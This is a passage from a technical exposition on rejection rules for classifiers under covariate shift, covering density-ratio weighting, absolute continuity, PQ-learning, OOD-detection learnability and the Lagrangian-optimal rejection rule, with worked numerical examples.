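The last two requirements are the same. The mismatch appears in both the July 2024 preprint and the version that Charusaie and Samadi published in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings. Charusaie's January 2025 slides, *Optimal Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer*, still list the positive weight for OOD detection alongside constraints of the form "$\le \delta$".

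The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which concern fairness constraints, or their main theorem, which applies to embedding functions in general. The theorem requires the bound to lie strictly inside the range of values the constraint can take. For the corrected vector, that range runs from $-1$, when the classifier declines all of $Q$, to 0, when it declines none. The bound $\delta - 1$ lies inside this range for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

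### Low-density inputs as the shifted distribution

Charusaie and Samadi also describe a simple case in which the designer needs no data from $Q$. They take $Q$ to be $P$ restricted to its low-density region, the inputs with $p(x) \le \varepsilon$ for some threshold $\varepsilon$. Let $s$ be the probability of this region under $P$. Restricting $P$ to the region and rescaling it to a total probability of 1 gives

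$$q(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/s & \text{if } p(x) \le \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \begin{cases} 1/s & \text{if } p(x) \le \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the region holds 5% of $P$, every input in it has a weight of 20 and every other input has a weight of 0. With $\delta = 0.2$, the classifier has to reject at least 80% of the region, which is $0.8 \times 5\% = 4\%$ of $P$. Out of 1,000 inputs from $P$, about 50 fall in the region and the classifier must reject at least 40 of them. No detector can avoid these false rejections, because the rejected inputs are ordinary inputs from $P$.

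This choice of $Q$ guarantees overlap, since $Q$ is a part of $P$. It also means that the limit covers only rare inputs of the kind already in the training distribution. If a photograph of an aeroplane has density zero under $P$, it also has density zero under $Q$. A classifier could therefore meet the limit by declining most of the unusual cats and dogs, even if it answered every aeroplane. A rule that declines whenever $p(x)$ is small would decline the aeroplanes too, but the constraint does not require this.

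### A lower bound on false rejections

The low-density case is an instance of a general bound. Suppose that no input has a weight above $W$. The limit on shifted acceptance requires a shifted rejection rate of at least $1-\delta$, so

$$1 - \delta \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] \;\le\; W\,\mathbb{E}_P[r],$$

and dividing by $W$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] \ge \frac{1-\delta}{W}.$$

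Each ordinary input that the classifier declines can contribute at most $W$ to the weighted sum, so declining enough of $Q$ takes a minimum number of them. How close the true minimum comes to the bound varies a great deal:

| Example | $W$ | $\delta$ | Lower bound | Lowest possible false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-density region with 5% of $P$ | 20 | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Three cells | 6 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
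| Three cells | 6 | 20% | 13% | 30% |
| Road camera | 20 | 5% | 4.75% | 92% |

The bound is exact when the inputs with the largest weight make up at least $1-\delta$ of $Q$. In the three-cell example, the third cell holds 60% of $Q$, which is just enough for $\delta = 40\%$. For $\delta = 20\%$, the classifier also has to reject two thirds of the second cell, where the weight is 1 instead of 6. The bound is much looser for the road camera because rejecting every night image is not enough, and most of the rejections under $Q$ have to come from day images, which have low weights.

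A designer can use the bound to rule out requirements that no detector could meet. If the false rejection rate may not exceed $b$, some inputs must have a weight of at least $(1-\delta)/b$, which is 19 when $b$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. If the largest weight is only 10, improving the score cannot satisfy both limits. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The road camera meets it with a weight of 20, yet no rule can satisfy both limits. Because the weights average 1, $W = 1$ is possible only if $Q$ and $P$ are the same distribution, and the classifier must then reject at least $1-\delta$ of its ordinary inputs.

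### Density depends on the coordinates, but the density ratio does not

Defining $Q$ by low density has a further difficulty. A density measures probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when the same inputs are described by different numbers. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the new density is

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p(x)}{\left|\det \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|}.$$

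The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose an engineer records only the brightness $x$ of each image, between 0 and 1, with density $p(x) = 2x$. The 5% of $P$ with the lowest density are the darkest images, those with $x$ below about 0.22. A second engineer records $z = x^4$ for the same images. Either number can be recovered from the other, but the density of $z$ is $1/(2\sqrt{z})$, which is lowest for bright images, so the 5% with the lowest density are now the images with $x$ above about 0.97. The two engineers would choose versions of $Q$ with no image in common, so meeting the limit for one would give no information about the other. A third engineer who records $x^2$ gets a density of 1 everywhere and has no low-density region to choose.

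The third case is possible quite generally. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use a known construction to turn any strictly positive density on a convex region into a uniform one, in any number of dimensions. They also construct a change of coordinates that gives each point a density chosen in advance, so the ranking of inputs by density can even be reversed. Earlier researchers found that models trained to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 photographs failed to identify pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar, and some of them blamed inaccurate density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh show that the problem can remain even when the density is exactly right.

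Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, an invertible change in how a computer stores an input should not affect whether it counts as an anomaly. A good representation may contain real knowledge about which images are alike, and they accept that it can help when data are limited, but they want designers to state such assumptions explicitly.

The density ratio does not have this problem. A change of coordinates divides $p$ and $q$ by the same determinant, which cancels:

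$$\frac{q_Z(z)}{p_Z(z)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

In the brightness example, let $Q$ be uniform in $x$. At $x = 0.25$ the densities are 0.5 under $P$ and 1 under $Q$. After the change to $x^4$ they become 8 and 16, so the weight is 2 both before and after the change. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) defines the ratio without coordinates by measuring both densities relative to the average of $P$ and $Q$ instead of volume. In the third cell of the earlier example, that average is 0.35, so the two densities are $0.1/0.35$ and $0.6/0.35$, and their ratio is again 6.

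Once $Q$ is fixed, the weights and the weighted rates are the same in any coordinates. In the low-density case, however, the choice of coordinates affects $Q$ itself, because the designer uses the density threshold $\varepsilon$ to decide which inputs belong to it. A value of $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only if the designer specifies the representation in which to measure density, such as raw pixel values.

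## What absolute continuity requires, and what happens without it

Weighted inputs from $P$ can fully represent $Q$ only if $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that every set of inputs with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. Without this condition, some set of inputs has positive probability under $Q$ but zero probability under $P$. Inputs in that set never enter the sample from $P$, so no weights can account for them.

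### Two meanings of absolute continuity

Charusaie and Samadi justify the reweighting step by assuming that both distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to volume and therefore have densities. Under this assumption, any set of inputs with zero volume has zero probability. But the assumption applies to each distribution separately, while the reweighting identity depends on how $Q$ relates to $P$.

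For example, let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and $Q$ uniform on $[2,3]$. Both have densities, but all of $Q$'s probability lies where $P$ has none. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is 0 everywhere on $[0,1]$, so every training input has weight 0. If a classifier answers every input, its shifted acceptance rate is 1, but the weighted average $\mathbb{E}_P[w(1-r)]$ is 0.

Conversely, $Q$ can be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ when neither has a density. A camera that stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255 produces only 256 values. These points have a total length of zero, so a distribution over them has no density. The designer can still weight each value by the ratio of its probabilities under $Q$ and $P$, provided every value that occurs under $Q$ also occurs under $P$.

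Absolute continuity can fail even when every input from $Q$ lies within the range of $P$. Suppose that brightness is uniform between 0 and 1 under $P$, and that $Q$ comes from a broken camera that always records exactly 0.5. Absolute continuity fails because the value 0.5 has probability one under $Q$ but probability zero under $P$, since a uniform distribution gives any single point a probability of zero.

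Other fields make similar assumptions under other names. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists absolute continuity, "positivity" in causal inference, and "support overlap" in importance sampling as conditions that researchers add to exclude inputs outside the training distribution's support.

### Splitting Q into two parts

Two standard theorems of measure theory describe what happens with and without the condition. According to the Radon–Nikodym theorem, if $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, there is a non-negative function $w$ such that

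$$Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\mathbb{1}_A]$$

for every set $A$ that has a probability, where $\mathbb{1}_A$ is 1 for inputs in $A$ and 0 for all others. Any two functions with this property are equal except on a set with probability zero under $P$. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses this function, the Radon–Nikodym derivative, as the formal definition of the density ratio. The converse also holds: if such a $w$ exists and $P(A) = 0$, the average on the right is zero, so $Q(A) = 0$ as well. Absolute continuity is therefore exactly the condition under which one set of weights gives the right rate for every rejection rule.

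The Lebesgue decomposition theorem covers all other cases. It splits any $Q$ into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ and a part that lies entirely in some set $N$ with $P(N) = 0$:

$$Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\mathbb{1}_A] + Q(A \cap N).$$

When both distributions have densities, $N$ consists of the inputs where $q$ is positive and $p$ is zero, and $w$ is the usual ratio $q/p$ everywhere else. The off-support mass $\eta = Q(N)$ is the share of $Q$ that no weighting of $P$'s inputs can represent. If $A$ contains all inputs, the formula becomes $1 = \mathbb{E}_P[w] + \eta$, so the weights average $1-\eta$ under $P$ instead of 1. The off-support mass is 1 for the two uniform distributions and for the broken camera.

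### Two estimates that no longer agree

The earlier identity $\mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] = 1 - \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r]$ relied on the weights averaging 1. With off-support mass, weighting the answered inputs and subtracting the weighted rejections from 1 give different results. Consider four cells, the last of which never occurs under $P$:

| Cell | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
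| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.4 | none |

The weights average $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6$ under $P$, and the off-support mass is 0.4. Suppose a classifier declines the third and fourth cells. Its true acceptance rate under the shift is 0.2, and weighting the answered inputs gives the same value, $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.2$. But the weighted rejection rate is $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$, so subtracting it from 1 gives an incorrect acceptance rate of 0.6.

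If the classifier declines only the third cell, its true acceptance rate rises to 0.6. Neither estimate changes, because no training input falls in the fourth cell:

| Cells declined | True acceptance under $Q$ | $\mathbb{E}_P[w(1-r)]$ | $1 - \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third and fourth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The true rate always lies between the two estimates. To prove this, let $u$ be the share of $Q$ that lies in $N$ and that the classifier answers. The Lebesgue decomposition gives

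$$\mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(1-r)] + u, \qquad 0 \le u \le \eta.$$

Since $\mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1-\eta$, the other estimate is

$$\begin{aligned}
1 - \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] &= 1 - \big(\mathbb{E}_P[w] - \mathbb{E}_P[w(1-r)]\big) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_P[w(1-r)] + \eta.
\end{aligned}$$

Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(1-r)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[1-r] \;\le\; 1 - \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r],$$

and the gap between the two ends is exactly $\eta$. The true rate equals the lower end when the classifier declines everything in $N$ and the upper end when it answers everything there. No calculation on inputs from $P$ can narrow the range, because two rules that differ only on $N$ treat every input from $P$ identically.

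Dividing both estimates by the average weight helped with sampling error in the three-cell example, but here it hides the problem. The resulting acceptance rate of $0.2/0.6 \approx 0.33$ and rejection rate of about 0.67 add up to 1, as they should. But 0.33 is the acceptance rate on the part of $Q$ that $P$ covers, and it is wrong for both rules in the table. A designer who knows the weights exactly should check their average before dividing by it, since an average well below 1 in a large sample is a sign of off-support mass.

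### What each form of the constraint guarantees

The previous section gave two equivalent ways to write the limit $\delta$ on shifted acceptance, one with the weight on the labels and one with a negative weight on rejection. Off-support mass makes them different requirements. The acceptance form limits the lower estimate and the rejection form limits the upper one:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(1-r)] \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \mathbb{E}_P[w\,r] \le \delta.$$

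The acceptance form needs absolute continuity only on the inputs that the classifier answers. If the classifier declines every input in $N$, then $u = 0$ and the estimate is exact, however large the off-support mass. The optimal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues does this, since it declines wherever $P$ has no mass. Declining these inputs is also sensible because nobody can estimate the classifier's error on them from training data. As *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out, the training distribution leaves the labels outside its support arbitrary.

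A trained network need not behave like the optimal rule, though, and the acceptance form does not require it to. The CIFAR-100 network described earlier answered 99.2% of random-noise images. If such images have probability zero under the distribution of photographs, every photograph has a weight of 0. The acceptance form then gives an estimate of 0%, so the network satisfies any limit.

The rejection form is conservative, because any rule that satisfies it also satisfies the true limit. For the noise images, it gives an estimate of 100%, slightly above the true rate. But its estimate can never fall below $\eta$. In the four-cell example with $\delta = 0.2$, even a classifier that declines everything has an estimate of 0.4, so no rule satisfies the constraint.

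When $\eta$ is below $\delta$, the rejection form can be satisfied, but it can require a high false rejection rate. It counts all the off-support mass as answered, which leaves only $\delta - \eta$ for the rest of $Q$. With $\delta = 0.5$ in the four-cell example, the classifier may answer only 0.1 of $Q$ in the first three cells. The lowest false rejection rate that achieves this is 40%, from declining the second and third cells. Under the acceptance form, the classifier need only decline a quarter of the third cell, for a false rejection rate of 2.5%. If it also declines the fourth cell, which adds nothing to the false rejection rate, its true acceptance rate is 0.5, as required.

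Off-support inputs are thus the hardest to account for by weighting, but also the cheapest to decline. The lower bound on false rejections from the previous section changes accordingly. With no weight above $W$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] \ge \frac{1 - \delta - \eta}{W}.$$

For the four cells, the bound is $(1 - 0.5 - 0.4)/4 = 2.5\%$, which the acceptance form achieves. If $\eta$ is at least $1-\delta$, the bound is zero or less, and a classifier that recognises the off-support inputs can meet the limit without declining any ordinary input.

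### New classes and unmistakable images

The likely amount of off-support mass depends on the kind of shift. The road camera's new site has more night images than the training set, but the training set contains both day and night images, so absolute continuity is plausible. It is less plausible when the shift introduces new classes. Narasimhan and colleagues remark that OOD detection, by its premise, concerns inputs wholly unlike those in the training data. If that is literally true, the off-support mass is 1.

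Their model of open-set classification, in which the training data lack one of the classes that occur in use, shows when the ratio exists. Let $t(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ in use belongs to the new class, and $\pi$ the overall share of that class. The density of inputs in use is proportional to $p(x)$ divided by $1-t(x)$, and to $q(x)$ divided by $t(x)$. Working out the constants gives

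$$w(x) = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{t(x)}{1-t(x)}.$$

If half of all inputs are aeroplanes, the earlier images with a 1% and a 99% chance of showing an aeroplane have weights of about 0.01 and 99. An image that certainly shows an aeroplane has no finite weight. If 90% of aeroplane photographs are of this kind, the off-support mass is 0.9, and the rejection form has no solution when $\delta$ is below 0.9.

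### What a finite sample can establish

Without further assumptions, no sample can confirm that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. Suppose the fourth cell has probability one in a million under $P$ instead of zero. Absolute continuity now holds, and the cell has a weight of 400,000. But a sample of 1,000 training inputs has a 99.9% chance of containing none from that cell, and such a sample looks the same as one from the original $P$. Knowing the weight helps the designer little, because for a classifier that declines only the third cell, the acceptance estimate now averages the correct 0.6 but is still close to 0.2 in almost every sample.

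An empty cell is good evidence of off-support mass if the designer knows that every cell with nonzero probability under $P$ has probability at least 1%. The probability of missing such a cell in 1,000 draws is then about 0.00004. For photographs, it is hard to justify any such minimum, or even to define the cells.

The same difficulty arises with ordinary continuous distributions. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) observes that ratios with no upper limit are quite common. For instance, let $P$ be the standard normal distribution and $Q$ a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation. Then $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, with weight

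$$w(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{3x^2/8}.$$

About 1.2% of $Q$ lies more than 5 units from zero, where the weights start at nearly 6,000. Fewer than one in a million inputs from $P$ lie there, so for any training set of ordinary size, that 1.2% behaves like mass outside the support of $P$.

### Guarantees that need no density ratio

One way to avoid the assumption is to give up estimating the shifted acceptance rate and limit the errors under $Q$ instead. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ-learning for this purpose. The learner receives labelled inputs from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and it has to produce a classifier $h$ and a rejection rule $r$ such that, with high probability,

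$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] + Q\big(h(x) \ne f(x),\ r(x) = 0\big) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the true labelling function, which must be the same under both distributions and belong to a known class of functions. $P$ and $Q$ can be any distributions, even ones with no inputs in common.

The assumption about $f$ replaces absolute continuity. Suppose the positive inputs form an unknown interval on a line, and the training data include positive inputs at 2.4 and 2.6. An input at 2.5 must then be positive, even if it has probability zero under $P$. An input at 5 could have either label if no training input lies near it, so the classifier should decline it.

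Goldwasser and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled inputs from $P$.
2. Look for another function in the class that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the inputs from $Q$ that the classifier still answers.
3. Decline all inputs on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Stop when no function disagrees on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs from $Q$.

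The true function $f$ agrees with $h$ on every training input. If $h$ still made many errors on the answered inputs from $Q$, then $f$ itself would be a candidate in step 2, and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm also never declines a training input, so it declines few new inputs from $P$. With $n$ inputs from each distribution, the false rejection rate is at most $\epsilon^*$ and the error on $Q$ at most $2\epsilon^*$, with probability at least $1-\beta$, where

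$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\beta)}{n}.$$

The VC dimension $d$ of the class is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Functions that divide a plane with a straight line have $d = 3$. For these, with $\beta = 1\%$, 10,000 inputs from each distribution guarantee only that false rejections stay below 16% and errors below 32%. With a million inputs from each, the bounds fall to about 1.9% and 3.7%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels achieved high accuracy, and most of the inputs it declined were capitals.

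PQ-learning places no direct limit on how many inputs from $Q$ the classifier declines, since in some cases it should decline nearly all of them. Instead, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the shifted rejection rate by

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] \le \mathbb{E}_P[r] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, also known as the statistical distance. In the four-cell example the distance is 0.7. The rule that declines the third and fourth cells has a false rejection rate of 0.1 and a shifted rejection rate of 0.8, so the bound is exact. When $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

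If shifted acceptance is limited to $\delta$, the classifier must reject at least $1-\delta$ of $Q$, and the same inequality implies a false rejection rate of at least $1-\delta-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. For the road camera, where the total variation distance is 0.38, a 5% limit therefore means rejecting at least 57% of the ordinary images. The bound based on the largest weight was only 4.75%, and the true minimum is 92%.

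However, PQ-learning does not replace that limit. A PQ-learner may classify every input from $Q$ if its labels are right, even when the designer wants those inputs rejected. PQ-learning also assumes that every input has a correct label among the known classes, so its guarantee does not cover new classes.

### How hard PQ-learning is to compute

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the function in a class that makes the fewest errors on a data set, which is intractable for many simple classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) proved that being able to learn when only one of the two kinds of error has to be almost entirely avoided, a less demanding task, is enough for learning with rejection under covariate shift. They also proved the converse, so these two problems are equally hard. Their algorithm trains functions from the class to distinguish between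 inputs from $P$ and inputs from $Q$, and declines to classify inputs that clearly come from $Q$.

Separating $P$ from $Q$ this way does not work on all inputs at once. Suppose each function divides the plane by a line through the origin, $P$ contains only the points $u$ and $-u$, and $Q$ also contains $v$ and $-v$. No line through the origin has $u$ and $-u$ on one side and $v$ and $-v$ on the other. Kalai and Kanade first split the inputs by whether the classifier labels them positive or negative. Each half then contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate the two points.

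Even so, PQ-learning is still hard when $P$ can be anything. An efficient method for rules as simple as "A and B and not C" would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Later work therefore assumes a convenient form for $P$ and leaves $Q$ unrestricted. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first PQ-learning algorithms whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of input features, for $P$ that is Gaussian or uniform over bit strings. The method repeatedly finds regions where nearly all the inputs from $Q$ are outliers and rejects any input that falls in them. The classifier's rejection rate on $Q$ again exceeds the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ by at most $\epsilon$.

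*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this to more complex classes. Its algorithm rejects inputs until the averages of non-negative polynomials of limited degree over the remaining part of $Q$ are at most about $R$ times their averages over $P$. It calculates these averages separately for the inputs that the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. A density ratio of at most $R$ would guarantee this bound for every non-negative function, so this condition is much weaker than a bounded ratio. For formulas made of $s$ "and" clauses joined by "or", with $d$ input bits drawn uniformly, the running time is $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$, compared with roughly $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ before.

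A related model, testable learning with distribution shift, allows the learner to refuse all of $Q$ when it detects a shift. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without assumptions on $P$, this is as hard as deciding input by input, though it looks much easier. The proof converts any algorithm for refusing whole distributions into a PQ-learner, which decides input by input. The construction divides the inputs into regions and declines a region if its probability under $P$ is at most $\epsilon$ times its probability under $Q$. Since the regions' probabilities under $Q$ add up to at most 1, the false rejection rate is at most $\epsilon$. The rule declines every region where $Q$ has mass but $P$ has none.

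*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ-learning to sequences of actions, for systems that imitate demonstrations and can stop when their environment no longer behaves as it did in training.

### Learning to detect OOD inputs from P alone

PQ-learning requires inputs from $Q$, which many designers do not have. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied learners that see only labelled inputs from $P$. Such a learner succeeds if, for every pair $P$ and $Q$ in some family and every OOD share $\pi$, its error approaches the lowest that any rule in its class can achieve as its sample grows. The error counts wrong labels and refusals on inputs from $P$, and answers on inputs from $Q$.

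Overlap between $P$ and $Q$ usually makes this impossible. In the extreme case, there is a single known class and $Q = P$. Answering everything then gives an error of $\pi$, and declining everything gives $1-\pi$, so the best choice depends on whether $\pi$ is below one half. A sample from $P$ contains no information about $\pi$, so the learner must choose the same rule whatever $\pi$ is. Fang and colleagues prove that learning also fails with any amount of overlap if the hypothesis class contains a rule that makes no errors on $P$ and a rule that declines all of $Q$. They suspect that learning may still be possible in special cases where the known classes themselves overlap, since no rule then avoids all errors on $P$.

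This seems to conflict with the weighted constraint, because absolute continuity implies overlap, but the weights contain information about $Q$ that Fang and colleagues withhold from the learner. Fang and colleagues also set a stricter standard. They require the lowest possible error for every $\pi$, whereas a limit on shifted acceptance fixes one acceptable rate in advance.

OOD detection remains hard even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. For rules based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. With one known class, the learner would also need a model that could represent almost every way of dividing these images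 into two groups.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the standard by letting the necessary sample size depend on the particular $P$ and $Q$. Non-overlapping supports are still not enough, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. They obtain positive results under further assumptions, for example when the density of either distribution changes smoothly, or when $P$ has a density and a convex support.

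Their simplest assumption is a minimum distance $\tau$ between the inputs from $P$ and those from $Q$. A learner can then restrict its answers to inputs within $\tau$ of a training input. It never answers an input from $Q$, and it declines fewer inputs from $P$ as the sample grows. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for pairs of data sets that differ in both content and style, such as photographs and handwritten digits. They warn that closer pairs, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, may overlap and so may not be learnable.

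A minimum distance would also make the acceptance form of the constraint exact. Only the off-support part of $Q$ has to lie more than $\tau$ from the inputs that occur under $P$, and the rest of $Q$ can overlap with $P$. A classifier that declines every input farther than $\tau$ from all its training inputs then declines the whole off-support part, so $u = 0$. In the example with uniform distributions on $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$, any $\tau$ below 1 works. For images, the designer has to choose $\tau$ and a distance measure without having seen the inputs the rule is meant to exclude.

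## The best rejection rule under the constraint

The best rule under a limit on the shifted acceptance rate rejects an input if the classifier's chance of error on it, plus a multiple of its density ratio, exceeds the penalty for rejection. The derivation assumes that the designer knows the chance of error and the density ratio exactly, and that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

### Deriving the rule

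Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal $c$. The designer's problem is

$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[e(1-r) + c\,r\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(1-r)\big] \le \delta.$$

The constraint does not depend on which label the classifier gives, so the classifier should give the most probable one, which gives $e(x) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. This leaves only the rejection rule to choose.

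Now charge a price $k \ge 0$ for shifted acceptance and add it to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(1-r)(e + k\,w) + r\,c\big] - k\delta.$$

This expression is the Lagrangian of the problem, and $k$ is its multiplier. The designer can minimise it one input at a time. Answering $x$ costs $e(x) + k\,w(x)$ and declining it costs $c$, so the classifier should decline when

$$e(x) + k\,w(x) > c.$$

It should answer when the sum is below $c$, and either choice is equally good when the two sides are equal.

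A short argument shows that such a rule also solves the original problem. Write $C(r)$ for the average cost of a rule and $A(r)$ for its shifted acceptance rate. Suppose that a rule $r^*$ of this form has $A(r^*) = \delta$, and let $r'$ be any other rule that meets the limit. Then

$$C(r^*) + k\delta \;\le\; C(r') + k\,A(r') \;\le\; C(r') + k\delta.$$

The first inequality holds because $r^*$ minimises the Lagrangian, and the second because $A(r') \le \delta$. Subtracting $k\delta$ gives $C(r^*) \le C(r')$. If the rule with $k = 0$ meets the limit, it is the best rule, because it minimises $C$ over all rules.

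The multiplier also measures how expensive the limit is. Lowering $\delta$ by one percentage point raises the average cost by about $0.01k$.

### Two familiar special cases

With $k = 0$ the condition becomes $e(x) > c$, which is Chow's rule. If errors carry no weight, it becomes $w(x) > c/k$, a threshold on the density ratio alone, as in the Neyman–Pearson form. Between these extremes, one can write the rule as a threshold on confidence that varies from input to input:

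$$\max_y P(y \mid x) < 1 - c + k\,w(x).$$

The more typical an input is of $Q$, the more confident the classifier must be to answer it. If $w(x)$ exceeds $c/k$, the classifier should reject the input even if it is certain of the label.

The rule matches Lemma 3.1 of Narasimhan and colleagues, who derive it for their version with prices. Their classifier declines when

$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})\,e(x) + c_{out}\,w(x) > c_{in}.$$

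Dividing by $1 - c_{in} - c_{out}$ gives the rule above, with

$$c = \frac{c_{in}}{1 - c_{in} - c_{out}}, \qquad k = \frac{c_{out}}{1 - c_{in} - c_{out}}.$$

For example, $c = 0.3$ and $k = 0.1$ correspond to $c_{in} \approx 0.21$ and $c_{out} \approx 0.07$. If $c_{in} + c_{out} = 1$, the division is by zero, but the error term disappears and the rule becomes the density-ratio threshold $w(x) > c_{in}/c_{out}$. A designer can choose $k$ directly as a penalty, or set a limit $\delta$ and find the matching $k$.

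### Solving the three-cell example

Take the three cells from the earlier example, with a refusal cost of $c = 0.3$, a limit of $\delta = 0.2$, and a chance of error for each cell. The classifier starts to decline a cell when $k$ passes $(c - e)/w$:

| Cell | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | Weight $w$ | Chance of error $e$ | Declined when $k$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.02 | 1.68 |
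| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.033 |

With $k = 0$ the classifier answers everything, since no cell has a chance of error above 0.3. The average cost is $0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.082$, but the shifted acceptance rate is 100%. Once $k$ exceeds 0.033, the classifier declines the third cell and the shifted acceptance rate falls to 40%. Once $k$ exceeds 0.10, it also declines the second cell and the rate falls to 10%.

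The 20% limit lies between these two values, so $k$ must be exactly 0.1. The classifier answers the first cell, which makes up 10% of $Q$, and declines the third. It can answer another 10% of $Q$ from the second cell, so it answers a third of that cell and declines the rest.

The false rejection rate is $0.1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.30$. The average cost is

$$\underbrace{0.6 \times 0.02}_{\text{first}} + \underbrace{0.3 \times \big(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.20 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.30\big)}_{\text{second}} + \underbrace{0.1 \times 0.30}_{\text{third}} = 0.122.$$

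The limit therefore raises the cost from 0.082 to 0.122. The second and third cells each account for half of the increase, although the third contributes three times as many rejections under $Q$ as the second.

Ranking the cells by density ratio alone would give the same rule in this example, but not for the hospital with the sharp, tilted and grainy scans. Tilted scans have a weight of 10 and grainy ones a weight of about 6.7, but the classifier should decline the grainy ones first, at $k = 0.0075$, and the tilted ones at $k = 0.019$, because it labels grainy scans less accurately. Any $k$ between these values gives the rule that was best for a 60% limit.

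### Ties, randomisation and NP-hardness

At $k = 0.1$, answering an input from the second cell and declining it both give a loss of 0.3, so the multiplier doesn't determine which to do. Only the limit determines that the classifier should decline two thirds of these inputs, which it can choose at random.

If the classifier can't randomise or divide a cell, it has eight possible rules. Only two meet the 20% limit: declining the second and third cells, and declining everything. The first is better, but it has a loss of 0.132, compared with 0.122 for the randomised rule, and its shifted acceptance rate of 10% is lower than the designer asked for.

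Sometimes the designer can avoid rejecting inputs at random. If the second cell contains many different images, the classifier can reject two thirds of them based on an irrelevant feature, such as the last digits of a file number. Charusaie and Samadi point out that a suitable set of inputs always exists when no single input has positive probability.

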